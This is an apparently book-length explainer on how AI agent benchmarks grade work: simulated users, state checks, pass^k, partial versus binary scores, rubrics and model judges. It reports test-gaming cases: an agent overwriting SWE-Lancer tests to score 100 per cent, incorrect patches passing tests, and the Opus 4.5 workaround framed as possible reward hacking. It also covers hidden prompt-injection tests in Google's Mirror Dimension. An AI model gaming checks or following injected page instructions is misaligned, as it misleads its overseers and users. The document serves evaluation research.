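A simulated user can reveal too much. If John had mentioned the SIM card in his first reply, the agent wouldn't have had to diagnose the second fault. The simulated user can also contradict its script. In an airline task, Sophia Silva wants to book two seats for at most $500 and will pay only with a certificate. If the simulated user agrees to pay by credit card, the agent makes a booking that its customer accepted, but the database doesn't match the gold state. And if the simulated user ends the conversation as soon as it says "yes, go ahead", the agent can't make the booking.

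Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user.

| Domain | Conversations | Errors that made the task impossible | Other errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% |
| Shop | 50 | 12% | 28% |
| Phone company | 50 | 6% | 10% |

τ²-bench attributes the simulated customer's lower error rates in the phone company tasks to the customer's tools, which tie its replies to the state of the phone. In the shop and airline tasks, only the script constrains the customer.

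GPT-4.1 failed 26 per cent of the shop's tasks. If the simulated user's errors made 12 per cent of all the tasks impossible, they caused nearly half of those failures, although the 12 per cent is a rough estimate from a sample of 50 conversations. Some of the "other errors" can also distort the results. The category covers every error that doesn't prevent success, including a simulated user giving away the answer, which may produce a false pass.

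Such an error can lead training to discourage correct behaviour. If the agent handles the same booking correctly in eight attempts but the simulated user hangs up too soon in one of them, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65.

Apple's *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 258 scenarios in which a simulated user sends pictures during the conversation. In one shopping scenario, the agent reads numbers from product photos, works out how many items to buy, and has to adapt when the user changes plans. Code checks whether the attempt changed the records, here the contents of the shopping cart, as the scenario requires. A model called the Agent Judge assesses whether the agent completed the task correctly, and a separate User Judge, also a model, assesses whether the simulated user behaved coherently.

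The User Judge's task is hard because a simulated user that behaves oddly or contradicts itself may be following its script. Some scripts require the user to change goals halfway, and others require it to misdescribe a picture to test whether the agent notices.

If a lab grades the simulated user separately, it can discard an attempt that the user spoiled instead of marking the agent down for it. Sergio Paniego, who helps maintain the environment framework OpenEnv, did something similar when he trained a model to paint. His grader had been giving a zero whenever the rendering software timed out, so he excluded those attempts from the training group, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). Discarding conversations is riskier, because a User Judge that is too strict would reject conversations with difficult customers, which an agent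 most needs to practise on.

Even when the simulated customer makes no mistakes, the agent's score depends on how difficult the customer is. Barres and colleagues made the customer a patient 41-year-old office administrator in some of the phone company's tasks and an anxious retired librarian who barely understands her phone in others. Agents did better with the administrator, but each task had only one of these personas, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) runs the same task once with an expert user and once with a non-expert, which separates the effect of the user from that of the task.

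### Google's copy of the web

An assistant in a web browser needs whole websites to practise on. In November 2026 Google's Chrome security team described Mirror Dimension, a closed copy of the web that it built for Chrome's "auto browse" agent. According to Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, the copy has thousands of simulated sites, including shops, local service marketplaces and social media feeds.

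The agent goes to a real address, such as www.youtube.com. The browser runs in an isolated system, which intercepts the request and passes it to a local program that returns a generated site. Chrome would normally block this as an attack, so the program issues a security certificate for each site, and Google has configured this copy of Chrome to accept these certificates.

Simulated sites should look real because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. Google found that an obviously fake address alone made the agent suspicious, and unfinished pages often did too.

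Agents also build the sites. A person describes what a visitor should be able to do, such as buying something with a coupon. A research agent turns this description into a specification that includes catalogue filters, a cart that keeps its contents, and a multi-step checkout. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then open the site, click and type, look at screenshots, and report faults to the builder, such as forms that accept invalid entries or pages that don't fit some screens. They check again after each round of repairs, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

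A simulated shop can pass all these checks and still be a poor environment for learning to shop. If the cheapest headphones always have the best reviews, the agent never has to weigh price against quality.

Google presents Mirror Dimension mainly as a place to test the agent's safeguards. Engineers hide malicious instructions in a page's text, images or accessibility labels and check whether the agent follows them. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026) reports that each engineer can now generate more than 1,000 variants of these attacks a day, compared with a few dozen by hand. The Hindi news site Live Hindustan points out that Google hasn't said how often its agent resisted the attacks.

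The team also wants agents to learn which information they need and when to ask the user for confirmation, according to Infobae's *Qué es la “dimensión espejo” de Google* (2026). Chrome's agent already tries to get permission before it completes a purchase, 9to5Google reports. This protects the user's money, but the request comes after the agent has chosen what to buy.

### Preferences and missing details

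Even a small gap in the instructions can make a task much harder. Calendar Gym, from the environment seller Turing, tests whether agents can schedule meetings when they can see only part of other people's calendars. Turing reported a success rate of about 90 per cent when the tasks gave each calendar's exact identifier. The rate was about 40 per cent when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

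Code can still grade such a task if the description fits only one calendar, which the agent has to identify. Preferences are harder to grade because only the user may know the missing detail.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Ohio State University, tests how agents handle requests with missing details. The agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps that belongs to a fictional person, Jordan Avery, and it gets a history of 3,051 things Jordan has done. Each of the 130 requests leaves something out. Some missing details are *inferable*, meaning the history shows them clearly, while *ask-only* details are available only from the simulated user, who answers questions but volunteers nothing.

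For example, Jordan might ask the agent to "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The history shows which restaurant Jordan means, but not the time or the number of guests. A model judge reads the trace and marks each criterion as met or not met. One criterion might be that the agent made a reservation, and others that it got the restaurant, time and party size right. The attempt succeeds only if the agent meets every criterion.

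Ning and colleagues also score the questions. Another call to a model judge splits the agent's messages into single requests for information and matches each one to the ask-only details. For each task *t*, let *U* be the set of ask-only details, *Q* all the requests the agent made, and *E* the ask-only details that it asked for at least once:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |U_t|} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |Q_t|}$$

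Suppose the agent needs to ask for the time and the party size. If it asks "Which restaurant, and at what time?", its recall is 1/2 because it requested one of the two necessary details, and its precision is 1/2 because only one of its two requests was necessary. An agent that asks nothing and books a table for two at 7 p.m. has a recall of zero, even if it guesses right.

Ning and colleagues tested seven agents. The table shows four of them.

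| Agent | Required actions completed | Full success | Recall of ask-only details | Ask-only criteria met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 40.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 21.1% |

The agents can operate the phone, but they ask the user too few questions. Even Claude Opus 5, which asked the most, contacted the user about once every three tasks. Adding an explicit step for clarifying questions raised recall and full success, but the agents also asked more unnecessary questions.

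Kimi K3 asked for 15.9 per cent of the details it could get only by asking, yet it met 39.3 per cent of the criteria that depend on them. The two figures are averaged differently, but the gap suggests that the agent often guessed right. Ning and colleagues tried to make guessing difficult by choosing values that differ from the app's defaults where possible. Training a model on the outcome alone would reward lucky guesses as much as good questions.

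iPrefBench can grade questions this way because every missing detail has exactly one proper source. Where Jordan's history gave weak or mixed evidence, the human reviewers changed the data until it showed a clear preference. This makes the grading more reliable, but it removes the cases in which a human assistant would have to use judgement. If Jordan took a window seat on six of the last ten flights, should the agent ask? That depends on how much a wrong guess would cost and on how much Jordan dislikes questions.

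The harder tasks include 11 in which the request contradicts Jordan's habits, 10 in which those habits have recently changed, and 13 in which the preferred option is unavailable. In those 13, the agent has to tell Jordan about the problem and then either choose an acceptable substitute or stop.

Environments also differ on when an agent should check with the user. In Barres and colleagues' simulated shop, the agent must get the customer's approval before every change to an order. In iPrefBench, asking Jordan to confirm the usual restaurant would probably lower the agent's precision, since the history already identifies it. In Microsoft's AutoBuddy, the agent that asked about the two invoice requests scored 0 on both. A traveller might want an agent to check before buying a non-refundable ticket but not before picking an aisle seat, and none of these environments has a rule that separates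 the two cases.

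## How does a program decide whether a task was done, and when is it wrong?

A program can check a value in a database, a number in the agent's reply or the contents of a file. Writing the code is usually easy, but choosing the right facts to check is harder.

### One refund, five checks

Suppose Ms Okafor tells an online shop that the lamp in her order, number 1042, arrived broken. The shop's policy allows a refund for the broken item only. The agent searches for lamps, opens order 1043 by mistake and refunds it. It then finds the right order and refunds that lamp too, but it never reverses the first refund. (The example is invented.)

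| Order | Customer | Item | Paid | Refunded at the start | Refunded in the gold state | Refunded when the agent stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1042 | Ms Okafor | Lamp | $40 | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| 1042 | Ms Okafor | Bulbs | $12 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1043 | Mr Lind | Lamp | $40 | $0 | $0 | $40 |

The agent also tells Ms Okafor that she'll get $40 back, and it saves a receipt as a PDF. The task's author could write any of five checks.

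| Check | What the code does | Result | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State comparison | Compares order 1042 with the gold state | Pass | Every other order |
| Answer matching | Looks for "$40" in the agent's message | Pass | The meaning of the sentence, since "I can't refund the $40" also contains it |
| Software test | Runs the shop's accounting code and confirms that order 1042 now counts as $12 of sales | Pass | Anything that no test exercises |
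| File inspection | Opens the receipt and looks for the order number, item and amount | Pass | Whether a customer could understand it |
| Nothing else changed | Compares all other records with their starting values | Fail | Anything that leaves no record |

Four of the five checks pass, even though the shop has given $40 to a man who didn't ask for it. The last check catches the mistake, but it has to be written carefully. Real software gives each refund a new identification number and logs the time of each change, so these values differ between attempts. The author has to make the check ignore them without ignoring anything that matters. The check also can't show whether the agent got Ms Okafor's approval before it refunded her lamp, because the database is the same either way.

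*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark built around checks of this kind. It has 507 tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and staff support at an online bank and a consulting firm. When an attempt ends, code lists everything that changed in the company's records. For a partial refund, it then checks that the order is right, that the refund exists, and that the agent didn't change anything for any other customer or item. In 30 of the tasks, a grader also checks the agent's final message for things like a required disclosure.

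The agent can make its tool calls in any order that leads to the right records. Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the steps the agent took.

### From checks to a score

The strictest way to combine checks is all-or-nothing. In ThinkingBox-Bench, each check *c* returns 1 or 0, and the verdict *V* on an attempt is the product of all *m* checks:

$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

A single 0 makes the product 0, so the refund attempt fails. With partial credit, the score is the share of checks that pass, perhaps with more weight on the important ones. The refund attempt would get 4/5, or 0.8, which seems generous. An agent that did nothing would get 0.2, because it would pass the check that nothing else changed.

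A faulty check also affects the two methods differently. Suppose a task has 27 checks, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of rejecting correct work. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a perfect attempt fails 24 per cent of the time, since 0.99²⁷ is 0.76. With partial credit, it loses 1 per cent of its score on average. But all-or-nothing scoring passes bad work less often, because the work must pass every check.

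A test normally covers many tasks, with several attempts at each. The usual summary is average success, or pass@1, which is the share of all attempts that pass. It gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the agent can repeat a success. This matters to a shop that handles thousands of broken lamps a year, because it needs an agent that gets the refund right every time.

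The researchers behind the original TAU-bench introduced *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") to measure this. It is the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all pass. If an agent makes *n* attempts at each task in a set *D* and passes *c* of them on task *x*, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\binom{c_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The lower term counts the ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, and the upper term counts the picks in which all *k* passed. Suppose an agent passes 8 of 10 attempts at a task, an average success rate of 80 per cent. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts, and all three passed in 56 of them, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47 per cent.

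Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in pass^3, the chance that three randomly chosen attempts at a task all succeed. Suppose one agent passes 8 of 10 attempts at each of ten tasks, while another passes every attempt at eight of the tasks and none at the other two. Both average 80 per cent, but pass^3 is 47 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second. The second agent is easier to use, because its owner can assign people to the two tasks it always fails.

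Li and colleagues ran 20 attempts at every task, so pass^20 is the share of tasks in which all 20 attempts passed, and pass@20 is the share in which at least one did. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5 per cent and a pass^20 of 47.5 per cent, or 241 of the 507 tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^20 would have been about 0.03 per cent, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. Kimi K3 was much less consistent, with an average of 57.4 per cent and a pass^20 of 17.6 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B, a far smaller model, solved 89 per cent of the tasks at least once and only 11 per cent every time.

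Some of this inconsistency may come from the simulated user rather than the agent. In τ²-bench's phone-company tasks, the simulated user's errors spoil 6 per cent of attempts. If those errors occur at random, even a perfect agent would get a pass^4 of only 78 per cent.

### Why a binary score can't be compared with a partial one

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes a benchmark of 108 long tasks on a desktop computer. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old-fashioned portal. It reads a guide, gathers receipts from email and a bank account, responds to a message that arrives while it is working, and asks the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

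The average task has about 27 checkpoints, each a condition that the computer's final state must meet. Code tests most of them. Model judges use yes-or-no checklists instead of giving a general impression. Their grades make up 11.5 per cent of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task.

The benchmark has two summary scores. Let *s* be the score on a task, between 0 and 1, and *N* the number of tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests a method for exploring new software, defines the two scores as follows:

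$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

The partial score is the average credit the agent earns per task, while the binary score is the percentage of tasks on which it earns full marks. An agent that meets half of the checkpoints in every task has a partial score of 50 and a binary score of 0, while one that finishes half of the tasks and never starts the others scores 50 on both. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints in a task, independently of the others, its partial score is about 95 and its binary score about 25.

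The ranking of real agents depends on which score is used. The first three rows below come from *OSWorld 2.0*, in the setting where agents could take several actions per step. The last row comes from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), in which the developers tested their own model.

| Model | Binary score | Partial score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |
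| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2 | 53.3 |

Opus 4.7 finished about six more tasks than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score. Qwen-CUA-Max and Opus 4.8 also rank differently on the two scores, though their binary scores differ by less than one task. Comparing Qwen-CUA-Max's partial score of 53.3 with Opus 4.8's binary score of 20.6 would make Qwen-CUA-Max look more than twice as good, when the two models are about level.

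Two partial scores aren't always comparable either. *RSIAgent* reports on 82 of the tasks, from an August 2026 release, and scores one as zero because its setup failed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) covers all 108 tasks from the June release, but lets its agents run commands as well as click. Its model judge and simulated user ran on the same Qwen model as the agent, whereas the original experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

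Which score is better depends on the purpose. The binary score is better for deciding whether to hand work over to an agent, because an expense claim that is missing only the final click still doesn't get anyone reimbursed. Partial credit better shows whether a weak agent is improving. It also helps in training if the checkpoints measure real progress, because GRPO can learn from a group of unfinished attempts when they score 0.3 and 0.6 instead of all scoring zero.

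### When a pass doesn't mean that the task was done

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for trusting a score. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent did the task. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven violated the first condition and seven violated the second.

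Their best-known example is the original TAU-bench. Some of its airline customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the gold state is the unchanged database, as it was for Ivan's air purifier. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that stops immediately, without reading the request, passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, had passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

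Answer matching added a few more false passes. In some tasks, the grader checked only whether the reply contained a short string, such as "4". An agent that printed the entire database would pass these as well, for totals of 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the shop tasks.

Pass^k doesn't expose an agent that does nothing, because such an agent behaves the same way every time. Its pass^k is 38 per cent for any *k*, which makes it perfectly reliable by that measure. Today's agents don't sit idle, so the flaw no longer distorts rankings as badly, but it would still reward an agent that refuses too quickly whenever refusing happens to be right. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a do-nothing agent's score beside the real results, which takes very little effort and would have revealed this problem.

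Software tests produce false passes when they cover too few cases. In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics chips, and the grader compares the code's output with that of a reference program on random inputs. One task computes the larger of *x* − 2 and 0. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 0, so code that returns 0 without computing anything would pass. The inputs also varied only in value, not in shape or memory layout. When tests covered such cases, the share of correct programs was 31 percentage points lower than reported.

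In a task from SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from open-source software, a plotting program crashed when data were missing. A correct fix would drop every pair with a missing value. One agent's patch instead dropped missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed the tests because both values were always missing together in the test data. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could use incorrect patches to pass about 5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the expert-reviewed version.

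In SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, an agent could even overwrite the tests and score 100 per cent without solving anything.

### When correct work fails

Most published audits look at false fails, perhaps because researchers want to know why a capable agent failed an easy task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two language models labelled all 150, and two groups of people independently checked 104 of them, including every one the models disagreed on.

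The graders wrongly rejected 16 successful attempts, and another 7 failures came from broken tasks. These 23 cases make up 15.3 per cent of the verdicts (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 22 per cent). In one case, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum but was still marked as failing. In another, the task was to display the battery percentage of a simulated computer that had no battery.

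| Benchmark | What the grader examines | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld (first version) | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

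WorkArena's result suggests that code is most reliable when it compares fields in structured records, though the sample was only 24 attempts. If a tenth of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 8 per cent of the time. The four reviewers also differed in how many verdicts they considered wrong, from 8 to 20 per cent of the 104 attempts they all labelled. Dong and colleagues didn't review any passes, so their audit doesn't show whether false passes were more or less common than false failures.

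False fails matter more as agents improve. Suppose 5 per cent of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer. Those tasks account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that passes half of the benchmark, but half of the failures of one that passes 90 per cent.

Each SWE-bench task has two sets of tests, which the agent can't see. One set fails on the original code and should pass after the repair. The other should pass both before and after, to show that the repair broke nothing else. OpenAI found in 2024 that some of these tests rejected good repairs. It had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

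In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that the reviewed version had the same problem. It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers examining each. At least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected working repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI audited the ones that looked most suspicious.

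Some of the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and others checked behaviour that the bug report didn't mention. This happens because a programmer who fixes a bug writes tests for her own fix. If she names a new function refund_total, her test calls refund_total, and someone else's equally good function with another name fails.

The benchmark also had a problem with task validity. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original human repair for some tasks, so a pass might show memory instead of skill. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The public set of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

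That recommendation didn't last long. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, which would be some 220 of the public ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that many tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, and that some models had copied the solution from the project's history. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, and its scores fall when correct work is marked wrong, so an outside check is useful. A separate audit of the full set, reported on the forum LessWrong in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names that the agent could not have known.

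Office tasks have a problem similar to the unknown class name. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk et al., 2026) notes that on ThinkingBox-Bench, an agent fails if it makes the correct decision but records it with nonstandard field values. In the refund example, the agent might give the reason as "arrived broken" when the gold state has "damaged".

This is a false fail only if the agent could not have known which reasons were permitted. If the shop's policy lists them, the agent broke a rule, and its entry may be missing from the monthly count of damaged goods. If the list exists only in the gold state, the agent did nothing wrong. The author could avoid the question by making the tool accept only values from a list.

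It is hard to tell how often this happens. Li and colleagues labelled each failure by its main symptom. On average, 10 per cent were changes that went through but left the records wrong, the category where a nonstandard value would normally fall. About 80 per cent involved tool errors or failed lookups that the agent didn't recover from. Since each failure got only one label, some of those may contain nonstandard values too.

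### A permitted route that the author had not foreseen

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a τ²-bench task in which a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow changes to flights in that class, and the task's author expected the agent to refuse. But the policy does allow a change of cabin, so Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights, which the policy allows in the higher class. The end state didn't match the gold state, so the attempt failed.

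Anthropic presented this as creative problem-solving and called the route legitimate, but acknowledged that in other settings, finding a way around intended limits could count as reward hacking. Anthropic was advertising the model at the time, but readers can check the policy, which is public and permits both steps.

The agent arguably succeeded, since the customer got the new flights and paid for a better cabin, and the agent broke no written rule. The gold state described only the outcome that the task's author expected, but the policy also allowed this one. Zhu and colleagues warn against this mistake, saying that the ground truth should include every state that a successful attempt could reach.

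An airline might still object. It sells basic economy cheaply because the buyer gives up the right to change, and whoever wrote the rule may not have wanted customers to get around it with two consecutive requests. The objection would be stronger if the agent then moved the customer back to basic economy, since she would have gained the right to change without paying for it. A human employee who was unsure could ask a supervisor, but the simulated airline has none, and its database doesn't record the rule's purpose.

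On the task as written, the grade was a false fail. If the airline is willing to sell the upgrade, the task's author should add a second gold state. If it isn't, one more sentence in the policy would prohibit this route, and an agent that took it would then deserve to fail. In training, a score of 0 would discourage the agent from looking for permitted ways to help, but a score of 1 would encourage it to look for gaps in the rules, including some a company wouldn't want it to use.

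### The case for programmatic checks

Despite these errors, there are good reasons to grade with code wherever possible. It is cheap, which matters because training needs so many grades. A single pass through CoreCraft's training set requires 16,000. Code also normally gives the same end state the same score, though OpenAI mentions SWE-bench tests that could fail merely because of the operating system or the version of Python.

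The most important advantage of grading with a program is that people can read the code, find mistakes and correct them. Zhu and colleagues did this with CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the intruder makes the database pause and learns something from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without running. Correcting this lowered the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Agents could also reach a supposedly forbidden server without attacking the website, and blocking this shortcut lowered the rate by another 10 points.

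Builders can look for such mistakes before they publish. For *OSWorld 2.0*, two people completed each task, and several agents then attempted it to reveal solutions that the task's author hadn't thought of. The reviewers looked for false passes as well as false fails. For example, a checker for the shortest walking route would have accepted a driving route if it tested only the points along the way.

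Repairs have limits, though. SWE-bench Verified was a repair in which three experts reviewed each task, and it took a better agent and another audit to show how much they had missed. Correcting the grading code also doesn't undo what a model has already learned from the wrong grades.

Some tasks are also hard to fix because nobody can list all the acceptable results. When the range of valid outputs is limited, *OSWorld 2.0* loosens the check or gives a model judge a narrow question. Otherwise, it makes the instruction more specific or removes the task. This keeps the scores trustworthy, but the benchmark loses some of the work in which people have the most freedom.

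## How is open-ended work turned into a score?

Suppose a bank employee gives an agent a folder of records about a bakery and asks for a credit memo, a short report on whether to grant a loan. If the bank lends, the bakery will owe $500,000 a year. Its accounts show $640,000 available to pay that, but $50,000 of this was an insurance payout after a flood. Without the payout, the bakery has only 1.18 times what it would owe, below the 1.25 the bank requires. An agent that doesn't subtract the payout gets a ratio of 1.28 and will probably recommend the loan.

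A program can't determine whether a memo is good, because good memos differ in wording, order and emphasis. An expert can make the question easier to answer by writing a rubric that divides it into smaller questions.

| | Criterion | Who can mark it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The memo is a Word file of at most four pages | A program |
| 2 | The attached spreadsheet gives a ratio between 1.17 and 1.19 | A program, if the task says which cell to use |
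| 3 | The memo points out that one supermarket chain buys 46% of the bakery's bread | A model judge |
| 4 | The memo explains why the payout isn't regular income | A model judge |
| 5 | The memo proposes a loan condition that would protect the bank if the supermarket left | A model judge can find the condition, but a lending expert has to decide whether it would work |
| 6 | The recommendation follows from the risks | An expert |

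Criterion 3 needs a model judge because the memo might say "almost half of all sales" without giving the figure. A model judge can also grade criterion 6 if the expert rewords it as "recommends declining the loan, or lending less". The expert then makes the difficult judgement before the attempt, and the judge only has to recognise the answer. But an agent that recommends the loan on condition of a guarantee from the owner would fail, even though its answer might also be right.

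In practice, few criteria check reasoning. The WorkForge team sorted 8,915 criteria from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. About 87 per cent checked whether the deliverable covered certain content, and 2 per cent checked its reasoning, according to *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents*.

### How experts write and test a rubric

Rubric writers usually start by doing the task themselves. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that depend on drawings, charts and scans. For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours gathering the files, producing a reference deliverable and writing the rubric. Nearly every criterion has a note on where in the files the answer comes from. A second expert in the same profession reviewed each task.

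Each criterion should make sense by itself. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, recommend criteria that a judge can mark without specialist knowledge or outside context. "Analyses customer risk well" doesn't meet this standard, but the criterion about the supermarket does.

The first test of a finished rubric is to grade the reference deliverable with it. If the reference fails a criterion, that criterion is either wrong or unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) automates this test for rubrics written by language models. It also has several models draft a rubric for the same question and keeps only the criteria that most drafts support.

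This test can't show whether a criterion rejects a different but equally good answer, so someone else has to do the task too. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), Vidgen, Mann and colleagues had experts do 96 tasks that they had neither written nor reviewed. This exposed a minor problem with the instruction, rubric or labels in 10 per cent of the tasks.

A rubric also has to separate good work from bad. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which grades software written by agents, refines its scoring instructions by comparing the resulting scores with ones that human graders have agreed on. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses programming tasks whose results a program can verify, and keeps a new version of a rubric only if it ranks more pairs of attempts in the same order as the verified results. This method can't be used for work such as credit memos, where rubrics matter most, because there is no verified result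 to compare with.

### What the model judge sees

The simplest judge reads what it is given and returns a verdict. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where *x* is the work, *C* is everything supplied with it, such as the instruction and the rubric, and *ŷ* is the verdict. If a necessary fact is in neither *x* nor *C*, the judge has to rely on what it already knows or guess.

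For each criterion, the judge in APEX-Agents gets the instruction, the agent's output, a log of the files the agent changed and the criterion itself. It doesn't see the trace. Another model first picks out the message or file that the criterion refers to, and a commercial tool extracts the file's contents. The judge then answers "met" or "not met" with a short explanation.

Other judges mark the whole rubric at once. A prompt in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives the judge the entire conversation, including tool calls, and requires a verdict on each criterion. This avoids rereading the conversation for each criterion, but a judge that has just marked one criterion as failed may be stricter on the next.

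Reading an agent's work isn't always enough to grade it. Singh and colleagues point out that extracted text leaves out charts and formatting, while pictures of the pages hide the formulas in a spreadsheet. In the bakery's spreadsheet, the agent may have typed 1.18 into the summary while the formula beneath it still counts the payout. A judge that reads only the summary will miss the error.

You and colleagues use the term "Agent-as-a-Judge" for judges that carry out checks of their own. At step *t*, such a judge chooses a check *a* on the basis of what it knows, *s*, and gets a result *o*, which it adds to its knowledge:

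$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad o_t = \Omega(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The grader gives its verdict after the last check. For the credit memo, it might check the work by opening the spreadsheet, reading the formula and recomputing the ratio.

The judge in MKA can display files as images and run code on them. It doesn't get the task's input files, because each criterion already states the expected value. On 50 tasks, it disagreed with the majority of three experts on 3.8 per cent of criteria (2.4 per cent were false passes and 1.4 per cent were false fails). Some false passes occurred when a deliverable mentioned the right value but gave a different one as the final answer. Some false fails occurred because the judge read the code of an interactive page without running it.

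A program is still better than a model judge at checking the state of software. *OpenComputer* (2026) graded 120 attempts against the same checklists using both a model judge and code. The judge first picked out the steps most likely to contain evidence, while the code inspected the application directly.

| Grader | Agreement with people per criterion | Agreement per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model judge | 92.2% | 95 of 120 (79%) |
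| Code | 97.3% | 113 of 120 (94%) |

The judge missed mistakes that are tiny on screen, such as two entries typed into the same spreadsheet cell instead of separate ones. It could search the record for evidence but couldn't query the application. More elaborate judges don't always do better. In a comparison of five on three benchmarks, You and colleagues found uneven gains, though those benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers, where there may be little to look up.

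### APEX-Agents: short answers from large projects

Mercor, a data supplier that also sells environments, published APEX-Agents in January 2026. To build it, teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers took roles such as partner or analyst and spent five to ten days on a fictional assignment, such as planning a wellness company's international expansion. One expert on each project played the client. The emails, spreadsheets and slides they produced became 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each.

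The experts then wrote 480 tasks, using three frontier agents to find out which ones were hard. This may have affected the ranking, because a task that an expert has revised until a certain agent fails is likely to be especially hard for that agent. The three agents used, running on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each passed about 18 per cent of attempts. The two leaders, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, weren't used for this and passed 24 and 23 per cent.

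The projects are large, but most of the answers are short. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to send a message. In one task, it has to give a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The rubrics average four criteria and cover only what the answer must contain. An attempt passes if it meets every criterion, however badly the agent presents the answer.

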